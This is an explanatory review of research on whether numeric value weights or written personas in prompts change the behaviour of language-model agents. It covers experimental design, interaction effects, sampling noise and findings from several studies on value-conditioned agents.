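# Numeric value weights and textual personas in language-model agents: which one changes behaviour?

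## What is a value-conditioned agent?

A value-conditioned agent is a language model whose prompt assigns it a set of values before it acts in a task. For instance, a researcher writes in the prompt that the agent ranks care for people above respect for authority, then puts the agent in a situation where the two conflict and records what it does. The prompt may state the values as numbers (Care 0.8, Authority 0.2), in words, or both. Numbers are useful because a researcher can set them exactly, compare them between agents and change them in small steps. But prompts that contain numbers often describe the values in words as well, and when the numbers and the description agree, either could cause a difference in behaviour between agents.

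### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is usually a word or part of one. It produces sentences by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. The model computes these probabilities using only its parameters, which were set during training, and the text, called the prompt. Developers usually put standing instructions at the top of the prompt in a block called the system prompt, which stays in place while the user's messages or the events of a game change below it.

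An agent is a language model run in a loop. An ordinary program describes a situation, the model replies with an action, the program carries out the action and describes the result, and the loop repeats. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), the situation is a scene in a text adventure game. The prompt contains a summary of the game, the player's character, a list of goals, the current scene and the available actions, and the model has to reply with the number of one action. Another version of the agent adds a passage to the prompt asking the model to play as a good and moral person would, starting with a request to be altruistic. Assigning values by prompt means only adding text like this, which may or may not change the probabilities of the model's replies.

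Agents can also run for longer and in groups. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents work in factories and starve if they run out of resources. Each simulated day, an agent forms a view of its surroundings, exchanges messages with its neighbours, chooses an action (work, explore, give resources away, attack someone) and writes a short summary of the day into a memory that covers the last three days. All the agents share one template. A program inserts the values into it as a few sentences, so the model receives them again each time it makes a decision.

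### Two vocabularies for values

Most profiles take their value names from psychology. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, divides moral intuition into five pairs, each a virtue and its opposing vice: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity (or sanctity) and degradation. Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, and loyalty, authority and purity the binding ones. A questionnaire scores people on the foundations by asking how much various considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, matter when they judge right and wrong.

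Human value profiles are rather flat. In *Patronus*, Sagar took average questionnaire scores for Americans with different politics and rescaled them to sum to 1. Liberals score 0.262 for Care and 0.174 for Authority, while conservatives score 0.195 and 0.215. To reproduce that contrast, an agent must respond to differences in the second decimal place. Sagar also notes that critics have questioned the moral foundations and how far findings about them generalise. Those disputes matter most when the agent is meant to stand in for a person, since an agent could follow a Care weight even if psychologists later redefined Care.

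The other common vocabulary comes from Shalom Schwartz, who defined ten basic values by the goal that each expresses.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Achievement | Success by the standards of one's society |
| Power | Control over people and resources |
| Security | Safety and stability |
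| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |

Schwartz placed the ten in a circle, with compatible values near each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides.

The same vocabulary can describe a model as well as instruct one. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) puts 242 questionnaire items to language models and condenses the response probabilities into ten numbers, one per Schwartz value. These numbers summarise how a model answers. The weights in a value profile are a request given to the model, so one has to check whether the two match.

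Designers also adapt the lists to their own settings. *Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, a different team despite the surnames) cuts the ten values to seven for ValuePlanner, a system that decides what a simulated person alone in a house should do. It drops Power, Tradition and Universalism, which have little relevance in that setting, and splits Security into a bodily and an environmental part. It also merges Benevolence with Conformity into a value called Stewardship, because with nobody else at home, caring for others and following rules both amount to looking after the house. The merger is reasonable there, but the merged value would be useless for deciding whether to let an injured person skip a queue, where caring for that person conflicts with following the rules.

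### One profile written three ways

In an invented example, an agent must decide whether to break a queue rule to treat an injured person. Its prompt may contain numeric weights, which are numbers for how much each value should count, each labelled with a value such as "Care" or "Authority". It may also contain a textual persona, a description in words of who the agent is or what it cares about. The value profile is everything the prompt assigns, in either form.

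| Form of the profile | Agent inclined to help | Agent inclined to keep the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | C: Care 0.8, Authority 0.2 | A: Care 0.2, Authority 0.8 |
| Words only | c: "you look after people first" | a: "you respect rules and rank" |
| Both | C with c | A with a |

The bottom row contains matched prompts, in which the weights and persona text express the same priorities. A researcher can pair C with a, or A with c, but someone who only wants a working agent has no reason to do so.

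Researchers use all three forms. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses only words. An agent that should value power highly gets a prompt that begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power" and goes on to mention status, prestige and dominance, following Schwartz's description of the value. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (Garzon-Vico, Komalapati and colleagues, 2026) also uses numbers, in simulations of real chief executives from the pharmaceutical and biotechnology industries. One version of each executive received scores from 0 to 10 on the five moral foundations (a minimum, a maximum and a mean for each), along with demographic details. Another received no scores but could search the executive's interviews, annual-report addresses and press coverage. A further version had both the scores and the documents.

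### Weights in a calculation and weights in a prompt

The word "weight" suggests multiplication, and in some systems a program does multiply. Sagar's MFT Patronus is a reinforcement-learning agent, which means that it learns by trial and error to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. That estimate is the action's Q-value, Q(s, a), for action a in state s. Before the agent chooses, the program adjusts the estimate:

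Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · r(a), where r(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ (viceᵢ − virtueᵢ)

Here wᵢ is the weight on foundation i. The terms viceᵢ and virtueᵢ are each 1 if the action's outcome involves that vice or virtue, and 0 otherwise. The parameter γ, which Sagar set to 10, controls how strongly morality counts relative to game reward.

Put the invented queue decision through this formula. Breaking the rule involves the virtue of care and the vice of subversion. With weights C, r is 0.8 × (0 − 1) + 0.2 × (1 − 0) = −0.6, so breaking the rule gains 6 points. With weights A, r is +0.6 and the same action loses 6 points. Change the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 and the bonus shrinks from 6 to 2. One could rename Care "Foundation 1" at this stage and every result would be the same, because the formula contains no words. (Words matter earlier on, when a language model decides which vices and virtues each game event involves.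 Sagar checked 150 of these judgements by hand and fully agreed with about 71% of them.)

By construction, changing the weights changes the quantity on which the agent acts, but how much its behaviour changes has to be measured. The liberal profile, with the highest Care weight, accumulated the least harm over the games (0.79, against 0.83 for moderates and 0.88 for conservatives). Given the Fairness weights, cheating should have followed the same order, but the moderate agent cheated least and the other two tied. The moderate agent also accumulated far more Care than the liberal one, mostly because the labelling model had marked one game's safety warnings as acts of care. Sagar attributes the uneven results to sparse labels, the situations each agent happened to meet and randomness in its exploration.

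ValuePlanner looks at first like a system of the same kind. Zhang and colleagues define an agent's persona as a vector **w** of seven weights and the total value of a course of action as

ΔV = Σₜ **w**ᵀ Δ**V**ₜ

where Δ**V**ₜ lists how much step t advanced each of the seven values. They write that the split between gains and weights lets them create diverse personalities "by simply modifying **w**". Their published prompts show where **w** goes, however. A language model, GPT-4.1, proposes the agent's goals, and it receives the weights as text under a heading about the agent's value preferences, together with a paragraph on what a high score on each value signifies. A second GPT-4.1 instance criticises the proposal. Its prompt does include the weighted sum, with instructions to estimate the gains and ask whether the total could be higher, but a formula in a prompt is also text, and no component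 forces the reply to obey it. Conventional planning software then works out how to reach each goal, without using **w** at all. Only when the agent has finished does a program multiply anything by **w**, in order to score what happened.

An agent that spends the day cleaning therefore gets a higher ΔV under a heavy Stewardship weight than under a light one, even if it does the same things in both cases, so a change in ΔV can't show that the weights changed behaviour. Another test by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They kept the starting situation fixed, shifted weight between Hedonism and Stewardship in steps of 0.1, and found a trade-off between the gains on the two values. If nothing else in the prompt changed, and the published templates suggest that nothing did, the numbers affected the plan. It is less clear whether GPT-4.1 treated 0.7 as a quantity. Their main measure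 of whether an agent fits its profile, a weighted Kendall's tau, compares two rankings, so an agent that used only the order of the weights could get a perfect score.

In a prompted agent, "0.8" is a few characters in a longer prompt. The model might treat it as a proportion, or only as a sign that Care outranks Authority. It might read 0.8 as simply "high", in which case 0.6 and 0.8 would produce the same agent. It might also hardly respond to the number at all. One can calculate the difference between 0.6 and 0.8 for MFT Patronus, as above, but has to run a prompted agent to find out.

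### Why numbers and words are hard to separate

Suppose the invented agent with C and c breaks the queue rule more often than the agent with A and a. The two agents differ in both their weights and their persona texts, and each difference would predict this result. The comparison therefore shows that the profile as a whole affected behaviour, but not how much of the effect came from the weights and how much from the text.

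This problem arises easily because the numbers and text in a profile tend to come from the same source. Researchers who have chosen a set of weights and want a readable persona will naturally write the persona from the weights. For the simulated executives, Garzon-Vico and colleagues instead derived the numbers from text. They computed the foundation scores by running text-analysis software over the same interviews, articles and addresses that the documents-based versions could search, so in the version with both, the scores summarise the accompanying text. They also tested scores and documents separately, which removes this particular overlap.

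A prompt without a persona still contains words that can affect behaviour, because every weight has a label. Prompts C and A both contain "Care" and "Authority", so the presence of a label can't explain a difference between them. But the number may only direct the model to one of the labels, and the model may then draw on everything it has learned from text about care (nurses, patients, kindness to strangers). In one sense that would be an effect of the number, but the number would hardly be working as a weight. Definitions make the effects of numbers and words even harder to separate. ValuePlanner's prompt has no biography, but each of its seven numbers comes with sentences about what a person with a high score is like, and those sentences partly serve as a persona.

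*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) requires its grading model to ignore any mention of a value by name and rate only the recommendations and reasoning in a response, so a text can't score high on benevolence just by containing the word. This rule does not address how a value's name in the agent's own prompt affects the agent.

Persona text can also contain more than a value. For their factory community, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write a prompt for and against each Schwartz value. The prompt for conformity includes "You follow rules", and the one against it mentions breaking rules when they conflict with personal conviction. Either text would come close to telling the invented queue agent what to do in the decision under study. An agent given only a number on the Conformity scale has to infer that conformity is relevant to queues. If the text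 influenced behaviour more than the number did, part of the reason could be that the text had already given the agent the answer.

### Who needs to know

Researchers who simulate people have the most direct interest in whether numeric weights change behaviour. Garzon-Vico and colleagues simulated executives because real ones rarely take part in experiments, and they gave each a separate set of scores so that individuals would differ by degree. If the model treats scores only as "high" or "low", a varied sample is reduced to a few types. Other simulations may only need distinct types. In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), the agents have different moral types, one of them focused on kin, and a separate model that was given only their behaviour identified the type with an accuracy of 0.89. That may be enough for a study of types, whichever part of the prompt produced them.

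The same issue arises when a developer adjusts a personalised assistant's answers to a user's value profile. Two users who rank their values in the same order but hold them with different strengths should get different answers, and will not if only the order affects the model's answers. Those who claim that changing the vector is enough to change the personality, as the ValuePlanner paper does, most need to show that the strengths also have an effect.

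## What would show that the numbers change behaviour?

The numbers in a prompt change behaviour if an agent acts differently when a researcher changes the numbers and leaves everything else alone, including the persona text. Testing this requires some prompts in which the weights and text don't match. In the invented queue decision, one agent gets the care-heavy weights C with the rule-respecting text a, and another gets the weights A with the text c. An experiment that runs these two mixed prompts and the matched prompts, Cc and Aa, has a crossed design. A researcher can write the mixed prompts directly or create them by shuffling weights among agents.

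### Changing one cue at a time

Suppose the four agents break the queue rule at these invented rates.

| | Text c | Text a |
|---|---|---|
| Weights C | 80% | 35% |
| Weights A | 70% | 25% |

Going down a column, which changes only the weights, lowers the rate by 10 points under both text c (80 to 70) and text a (35 to 25). Going along a row, which changes only the text, lowers it by 45 points in both rows. In this example, the weights change behaviour, but the text changes it far more.

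The usual definitions come from the statistics of experiments with several treatments. Pashley, Hunter and colleagues (2022), in *Causal inference from treatment-control studies having an additional factor with unknown assignment*, call the effect of changing one factor at a fixed level of the other a conditional effect. A main effect is the average of a factor's two conditional effects. The interaction is half the difference between them, and it measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other. If Y(w, t) is the rule-breaking rate with weights w and text t, then

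- effect of the weights with text t: W(t) = Y(C, t) − Y(A, t)
- effect of the text with weights w: T(w) = Y(w, c) − Y(w, a)
- main effects: W = ½[W(c) + W(a)] and T = ½[T(C) + T(A)]
- interaction: I = ½[W(c) − W(a)]

According to the historical review *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), the statistician Frank Yates included the half in the last line partly so that simple addition and subtraction would give the differences between treatments. Here, W(c) = W + I and W(a) = W − I. In the invented table, W is 10, T is 45 and I is 0.

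A researcher who runs only the matched prompts sees 80% and 25%, a difference of 55 points. By the definitions above, that difference equals W + T, because the interaction cancels out. The difference would also be 55 points if the weights contributed all of it and the text nothing, if the reverse were true, or if the weights had a small negative effect and the text made up for it. The mixed prompts give a second equation, Y(C, a) − Y(A, c) = W − T, which is 35 − 70 = −35. The negative result means that behaviour mostly follows the text when the two cues disagree.

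Pashley and colleagues study a milder version of this problem, in which the experimenter randomises one factor and someone else chooses the other. In their example, a surgical trial assigns the type of incision but lets the hospital choose how to close the uterus. If that choice is independent of the incision, a simple comparison of incisions still gives an average of the incision's effects under the two closing methods, though it may combine them in the wrong proportions. In matched prompts, the weights determine the persona text, so a simple comparison adds the whole effect of the text to the effect of the weights. Assigning persona texts to agents at random, independently of their weights, would remove that bias.

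Whether the weights and the text interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. The invented table has no interaction in percentage points, but many analyses of yes-or-no decisions use odds. Changing the weights from A to C multiplies the odds of breaking the rule by 1.71 under text c and by 1.62 under text a, which is a small interaction on that scale. This report uses percentage points because they are easier to relate to what the agents did.

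### When either cue is enough

Now take a second invented table.

| | Text c | Text a |
|---|---|---|
| Weights C | 80% | 80% |
| Weights A | 80% | 25% |

The matched prompts again give 80% and 25%, so only the mixed cells distinguish this agent from the previous one. Here, one cue in favour of care is enough to raise the rate to 80%, and a second has no further effect. The weights have no effect under text c and an effect of 55 points under text a. The weights and the text each have a main effect of 27.5 points, and the interaction is −27.5 points. The average effect describes this agent poorly, because every change to its prompt moves the rate by either 0 or 55 points.

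A common way to find out which part of a prompt matters is to delete one part and see whether behaviour changes. Suppose the agent breaks the rule in 25% of runs with no profile, and in 80% with C alone, c alone, or the matched prompt Cc. Deleting either the text or the weights from Cc leaves the rate at 80%, because the other cue remains. Someone who ran only these two deletions might conclude that neither cue matters, although each raises the rate by 55 points on its own.

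Philosophers call this overdetermination, meaning that an effect has several causes, each sufficient without the others. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that it leads researchers to miss causes when they study neural networks by altering one internal component at a time. His argument is about components, but it also applies to sentences in a prompt. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, found an example in text while building a system that decides which retrieved sentences a language model should receive. When they scored each sentence in a passage by the effect of leaving it out, duplicated sentences scored near zero.

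Chen and colleagues avoid this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what an item adds over every order in which the items could be added. Weights C add 55 points if they come first and 0 if they come after the text, so their Shapley value is 27.5, and so is that of the text. That is better than two zeros, but an agent for which each cue always added 27.5 points would get the same two values. One therefore still needs the rates with both cues, with each cue alone and with neither.

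Value profiles are likely to contain redundant information, because a persona written from the numeric weights nearly duplicates them. If removing the numbers doesn't change an agent's behaviour, the numbers were unnecessary in that prompt, but they could still affect behaviour in other prompts.

### Three claims about the numbers

If changing the weights while holding the text fixed changes the agent's behaviour, that supports the claim that the numbers make some difference. People often want to claim more, either that behaviour follows the size of the numbers or, more strongly still, that the agent trades values off at the rates given by the numbers. Each of these stronger claims needs its own evidence.

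The 10-point effect in the first invented table comes from comparing Care weights of 0.2 and 0.8. Suppose we also tested 0.4 and 0.6 under text a, with Authority taking the remainder. An agent that used only the order of the weights might produce rates of 25%, 25%, 35% and 35%, while one that followed their size might produce 25%, 28%, 32% and 35%. The numbers change both agents' behaviour, and the two-by-two table would show the same effect for each, but only the second agent's results support the claim that the size of the weights matters.

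Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfectly Imperfect*, show how much the apparent effect of a number's size can depend on what is measured. They had agents simulate people with graded levels of personality traits, enjoyment of hard thinking, and cognitive reflection (the tendency to check an intuitive answer before giving it). For one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, they stated the levels as numbers in some runs and as graded descriptions in others. The agents then filled in questionnaires and took two tests made of trick questions, such as how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. (Many people calculate 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.) On the questionnaires, the assigned levels accounted for 74–93% of the variation in enjoyment of thinking and 79–96% of the variation in personality traits. On the trick questions, every Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent got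 full marks, whatever reflection level its prompt stated and whether the level was a number or a description.

Three other models did respond to the assigned reflection level, but only in part. On one of the tests, between 49% and 82% of their agents got full marks, against 8% of the people in the comparison group, and most of the remaining agents got none or one of the four questions right. The five-step scale had produced something closer to two types of agent. Reflection is partly an ability, and it may be harder to prompt a model to be worse at puzzles than to favour care over authority, so these results don't predict what value weights will do. They do show that a prompt can produce a close fit on a questionnaire and have no effect on a task. Lin (2025) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that asking a model how a highly conscientious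 person would organise a week mainly measures whether it follows instructions, which is a reason to expect this mismatch. The test for the queue agent is whether it breaks the rule, and its answer to "how much do you value care?" is weak evidence about that.

The claim about trade-offs requires the most evidence. If weights work as they do in Sagar's formula, then Care 0.8 and Authority 0.2 make one unit of care worth four units of authority, and 0.6 and 0.4 make it worth one and a half. An agent that follows the first rate should be indifferent between breaking and keeping the rule when the loss of authority is four times the gain in care. A single queue decision can't test this, since it offers only one gain and one loss. The researcher has to vary how badly the person is hurt and how serious the breach is, measure both on scales with defined units, and estimate the trade-off rate from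 the agent's choices. An agent whose rule-breaking rises smoothly with its Care weight might still treat one unit of care as worth two of authority when its weights imply four.

An agent with a Care weight of 0.8 that calculated with its weights and had nothing else at stake would break the rule every time. The weight does not specify how often to break the rule, so a rule-breaking rate of 80% would not be a sign of accuracy.

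### How much would behaviour vary anyway?

All these effects are differences between rates, and one can only estimate a rate. A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce rule-breaking on one run and obedience on the next. With 100 runs per cell, the estimated difference between 80% and 70% has a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 100) ≈ 0.061,

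or about 6 points. A 95% interval around the 10-point effect would run from about −2 to 22, which includes no effect. The main effect uses all four cells and has a standard error of about 4.4 points. Yates had already noted the price of looking at conditional effects separately: their standard error is √2 times as large, or roughly that when the cells vary by different amounts, as here.

Sampling noise can be large relative to the effects of prompts. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each. Differences between prompts explained 36% of the variation in how original the ideas were, and repeated runs of the same prompt explained about 11%. Prompts explained only 4% of the variation in the number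 of ideas, and repeated runs explained 34%. A researcher who ran each prompt once could not have separated the two sources and might have attributed chance differences to the prompts.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes a model choose its most probable token, which reduces this noise but does not eliminate it. The remaining causes Lin lists are rounding differences in parallel computation, changes to the provider's infrastructure, and unannounced model updates.

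The researcher's own choices add two more sources of noise. One is the order of the available actions, since a model may favour whichever is listed first. The other is the wording of the persona text, since "you look after people first" is only one of many sentences with that meaning. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026), which compares how often models prefer one item to another, the prompt's wording typically accounted for 1–20% of the variation in win rates, beyond what sampling alone would produce.

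Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured these sources side by side. He took American consumers' complaints about financial companies and told two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, to rewrite each one in 36 styles while keeping every fact. Each style was meant to match a persona with a particular age, education, social position and type of home area. Each model then decided from its own rewrites whether the complainant should receive nothing, a non-monetary correction or money. A third model, Jev, decided on both sets. Priest used only Jev for the variance analysis. It returns a probability for each remedy, so it reveals shifts too small to change the final choice. He had Jev score 1,000 complaints in all 36 styles from both rewriters, with the three remedies in all six orders, and divided the variation in the probability of a monetary remedy among the possible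 sources.

| Source of variation within a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Persona effects shared by both rewriters' versions | 1.6% |
| Other separable persona effects | 0.06% |
| Which model wrote the version | 47% |
| Particular combination of complaint, persona and rewriter | 39% |
| Option order and noise between scorings | 12% |

Requiring a persona effect to appear in both rewriters' versions is a good safeguard. If only one model had rewritten the complaints, each persona would have had a single version of each complaint, and quirks of wording would have looked like effects of the persona. The 39% term is probably mostly paraphrase, but it could include persona effects that one rewriter conveyed and the other didn't. Priest chose this analysis after seeing his main results, and says so.

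**The personas in this experiment governed only how the complaints were worded.** The instructions asked the deciding models for fair and impartial assessment and assigned them no persona, so the 1.6% is not an estimate of how much the text c or a would affect the queue agent. The share can be much larger when researchers assign the persona to the model that responds. *Stable Personas* (2026) varied how intensely the model was told to express a persona. This assignment explained 92% of the variation in the model's descriptions of itself and 90% of the variation in observers' ratings, while prompt wording explained less than 1%. But those scores measured how strongly the persona showed, which is close to measuring whether the model followed the instruction. A share of variance also depends on how different the personas are, so neither figure would transfer to a new experiment.

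The method does transfer. A queue experiment can include several paraphrases of each persona text and both orders of the actions in every cell. The gap between C and A can then be compared with the gap between two paraphrases of c with the weights unchanged. Priest's results are also a reason not to treat a small share as no effect. Complaints in older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, and most of these differences appeared again in complaints he had set aside to check them. In those complaints, however, no gap in the rate of monetary remedies exceeded half a percentage point, while GPT-4o-mini made different monetary decisions on two versions of the same complaint 3.8% of the time.

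Priest also checked that his deciders responded to things that ought to matter. He edited complaints into two versions, one with a documented bank error and one in which the problem was the customer's own fault. The difference in outcome between the two versions was 49 to 387 times the largest persona gap, depending on the decider. The queue experiment needs a similar check. If an agent breaks the rule equally often for a heart attack and a grazed knee, we can learn little about the weights from their small effect, because the agent may be insensitive to everything in the scene.

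### What does one run count as?

Running one prompt 1,000 times gives a precise rate for that prompt, but almost no information about how the weights affect conflicts between care and authority in general, because every run has the same injury, queue and wording. The model may have learned a strong rule about medical emergencies, and the weights might matter much more if the conflict concerned a lost child or a hungry colleague.

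Lin distinguishes the unit of observation, here a single reply, from the experimental unit, the smallest thing the researcher samples or manipulates independently. Treating replies as independent participants is called pseudoreplication, and it makes results look more certain than they are. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the distinction by grouping each test prompt with its paraphrases and all the replies to it. It then computes statistics within each group before comparing across groups. One of its measurements has 195 rows but only 75 groups.

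For a claim about a kind of conflict, the unit of analysis should be the scenario. In each scenario, one holds the persona text fixed and subtracts the rule-breaking rate under A from the rate under C. That produces one difference per scenario, however many runs went into it, and the differences are the data for the general claim. If there are S scenarios and R runs per cell in each, the variance of the average difference is

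τ² / S + σ² / (S × R),

where τ² is how much the true effect varies between scenarios and σ² is the run-to-run variance of a difference. Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose the true effect varies with a standard deviation of 15 points. A thousand runs per cell of the queue alone leave a standard error of about 15 points for the average effect across scenarios. Forty runs per cell in each of 25 scenarios cost the same and reduce it to about 3.6.

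The same reasoning applies to anything else the conclusion is meant to cover. A claim about caring personas in general needs several caring texts, and a claim about language models needs several models. Lin recommends treating comparisons among fewer than about five models as describing only those models. In longer simulations, the independent unit can be larger than one agent. In the factory community of Zhang and colleagues, for instance, one agent's violence may alter what its neighbours do for days. Testing the effect of weights there would require running the whole community many times and counting each run as one observation.

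## Do agents follow numeric weights given without a persona?

Agents respond to numbers in their prompts, most clearly when they fill in questionnaires. There is much less evidence that they follow numeric weights alone, because researchers usually surround the numbers with text. Some define each trait and describe how people with a lot of it behave. Others add demographic details or translate the number into a label such as "prosocial". Only one of the four experiments below gave agents a list of labelled numbers with no description of who they were, and its comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the numbers.

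That experiment is also the only one about moral values. The other three assign personality traits, thinking styles or a preference about sharing. But a trait score in a prompt is the same kind of instruction as a Care weight, because both attach a number to a label.

### Answers to questionnaires

A direct way to test whether an agent follows a number is to raise the number in steps, keep the rest of the prompt the same, and measure how behaviour changes, which researchers call a dose-response. Cho and Cheong (2025), in *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, measured this for the Big Five, the personality traits that psychologists use most: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They gave three fairly small language models (LLaMA3-8B, Mistral-25B and Phi4-14B) a score out of 100 for each trait. They then varied one score across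 ten levels from 0 to 90, kept the other four at 50, and had the model fill in two standard questionnaires at each level, the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and the longer IPIP-NEO-120.

Each score came with a definition of the trait and a description of the behaviour that goes with it. A "simple" prompt described the five traits in general terms, a "specific" one described six narrower facets of each trait, and a third combined the two. The descriptions stayed the same while the score changed, so the score must have caused any consistent change in the answers. However, the design doesn't show what effect a score would have without the text.

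Five traits, two questionnaires, three models and three prompts give 90 correlations between the assigned score and the measured one. A correlation of 1 would mean that the measured score rose in a straight line with the assigned one. Of the 90 published correlations, 74 are above 0.85. Twelve of the other 16, including all of the lowest, come from LLaMA3-8B.

| LLaMA3-8B | Simple prompt | Specific prompt | Combined prompt |
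|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, BFI | 0.486 | 0.823 | 0.767 |
| Openness, IPIP-NEO-120 | −0.235 | 0.893 | 0.558 |
| Conscientiousness, BFI | 0.814 | 0.700 | 0.888 |
| Conscientiousness, IPIP-NEO-120 | 0.737 | 0.032 | 0.822 |

Cho and Cheong take the first row as a sign that detailed descriptions help a model adjust the strength of a trait, especially an abstract one like openness. The second row fits that explanation, but conscientiousness doesn't, because the detailed description removed almost all of the number's effect on the longer questionnaire. For this model, the text around a number could determine whether the number had any effect, but more text did not reliably help. The other two models had correlations of at least 0.8 under every prompt, so the problem may be mostly due to this model being weak.

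An agent can also reach a correlation above 0.85 without fine control. One that gave the same set of answers for every score below 50 and another set for every score from 50 up would have a correlation of 0.87 over the ten levels. One that distinguished only low, medium and high could reach 0.94. Most of these results therefore show that answers move in the right direction as the number rises, but not that an agent answers differently at 60 and 70.

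Cho and Cheong also tested scales with a maximum of 10, 25, 50 and 100. They gave 50 agents random scores on each scale, then compared the agents' answers with the assigned scores after converting both to a common scale. Agents usually came closest on the 10-point scale. This suggests that the models did not treat the scores simply as proportions, because if they had, 7 out of 10 and 70 out of 100 should have worked equally well.

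Cho and Cheong added numbers to verbal descriptions, whereas Weatherhead and colleagues replaced the words with numbers. Weatherhead's team ran each format twice in Claude Sonnet 4.6, with 471 agents per run. One run used the profiles of real participants, and the other used synthetic profiles sampled to resemble them. The profiles gave levels for seven traits: the Big Five and the two aspects of thinking described earlier. Every prompt also stated demographics, so the numeric agents still had some biographical information.

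Numeric weights gave the better match on the questionnaires. The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the agents' and the human participants' score distributions (0 means they are identical), and the typical error between the level in an agent's prompt and the level its answers implied. Where the two runs in a format differed, it gives both figures.

| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Numbers | Verbal descriptions |
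|---|---|---|
| Divergence from people, enjoyment of thinking | 0.10, 0.12 | 0.15, 0.17 |
| Divergence from people, Big Five average | 0.14 | 0.17, 0.18 |
| Error against the assigned levels, all seven traits | 0.534, 0.555 | 0.612, 0.629 |

One likely reason is that questionnaire answers are numbers. An agent with a stated level of 3.8 on a five-point scale can choose ratings that average about 3.8, while a description such as "fairly high" leaves it to guess the number. If so, the advantage may not carry over to the invented queue decision, where the agent must either keep or break the rule and has no scale to copy a number onto.

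### Moral verdicts

The prompt closest to a bare list of weights comes from *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 1,618 everyday moral dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and strangers judge whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each dilemma to remove the forum's style. The researchers then compared the share of commenters who found the behaviour acceptable with the share of model runs that did. Their main baseline pooled verdicts from ten models given no profile, and it differed from the human share by 22 percentage points on average.

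They suspected that the models drew on too few values. In the explanations that accompanied the verdicts, ten values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions, against 35.2% of people's. So they built profiles from the commenters' explanations, in three steps:

1. They sorted the values that people had mentioned into 60 categories, such as Family, Privacy and Punctuality, and counted how often each occurred. This gave an overall distribution, G₀.
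2. For each topic t, they fitted a distribution G_t ~ Dirichlet(αG₀) with α = 10, which lets a topic's mix of values depart moderately from the overall one.
3. For each human verdict on a dilemma, they sampled one profile from the distribution for its topic and had a model judge the dilemma with that profile in its prompt.

The preprint *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt. In it, the agent is introduced as a moral evaluator with 60 values, each scored from 0 (no relevance) to 1 (the utmost importance), and is asked to judge entirely by that profile. The prompt is the best of the four for this report's question because it contains no biography and no account of how a person with these values behaves.

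With the profiles, the average gap between models and people fell from 22 points to 8. On the dilemmas that divided people most, it fell from 31 to 5. On 300 new dilemmas that the researchers collected and had not used to build the list of values, it fell from 24 to 11. Adding the profiles clearly changed the verdicts, but it is unclear which part of them caused the change, because the baseline prompt had neither numbers nor value names and the researchers ran no version with the names alone.

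The numbers might also have had less effect than the format suggests. Russo and colleagues describe a profile as a few values with normalised weights, for example the three most prominent values in a sample. If the agents received such profiles in the 60-value format, most of the scores would have been 0. The profile would then mainly have identified three values for the agent to consider, and a list of their names might have worked just as well.

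An agent can also match people more closely without weighing anything. Where people split almost evenly, it can do this simply by varying its verdicts. In the most divided group of dilemmas, the majority was 50–60%, so the expected acceptance rate from coin flips would be within 10 points of the human share on every dilemma. Across all the dilemmas, coin flips would miss by roughly 25 points, so pure chance can't explain an average gap of 8. But if each run has a different list of values, the change of list might explain it by tipping the verdict in close cases and leaving clear ones alone, whatever weights the list contains.

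Two of the other methods that Russo and colleagues tried count against this explanation. One gave models personas with a sampled age and gender. The other gave them personas with three scores from −1 to +1, for age, gender and political leaning, and explained each score in words. These prompts also varied from run to run, but the gaps were 29 and 27 points, worse than the pooled baseline. Russo and colleagues also sampled profiles over six moral foundations (the five introduced earlier plus liberty) in the same way as the 60-value profiles. They tried two ways of deriving these profiles from the human explanations, and neither improved on the baseline. The content of the 60-value profiles therefore seems to matter, and variation alone is not enough.

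The failure of the foundation profiles is a concern for anyone who uses Care and Authority weights. Russo and colleagues think the foundations are too broad to guide a verdict on a particular dilemma. But their result concerns agreement with people, and weights could change many verdicts without bringing them closer to the human ones. Comparing verdicts on the same dilemma from agents with high and low scores for, say, Family would show whether agents followed the weights. The experiment generated about 32 profiles per dilemma, which could be enough for this comparison, but the published results report only the totals.

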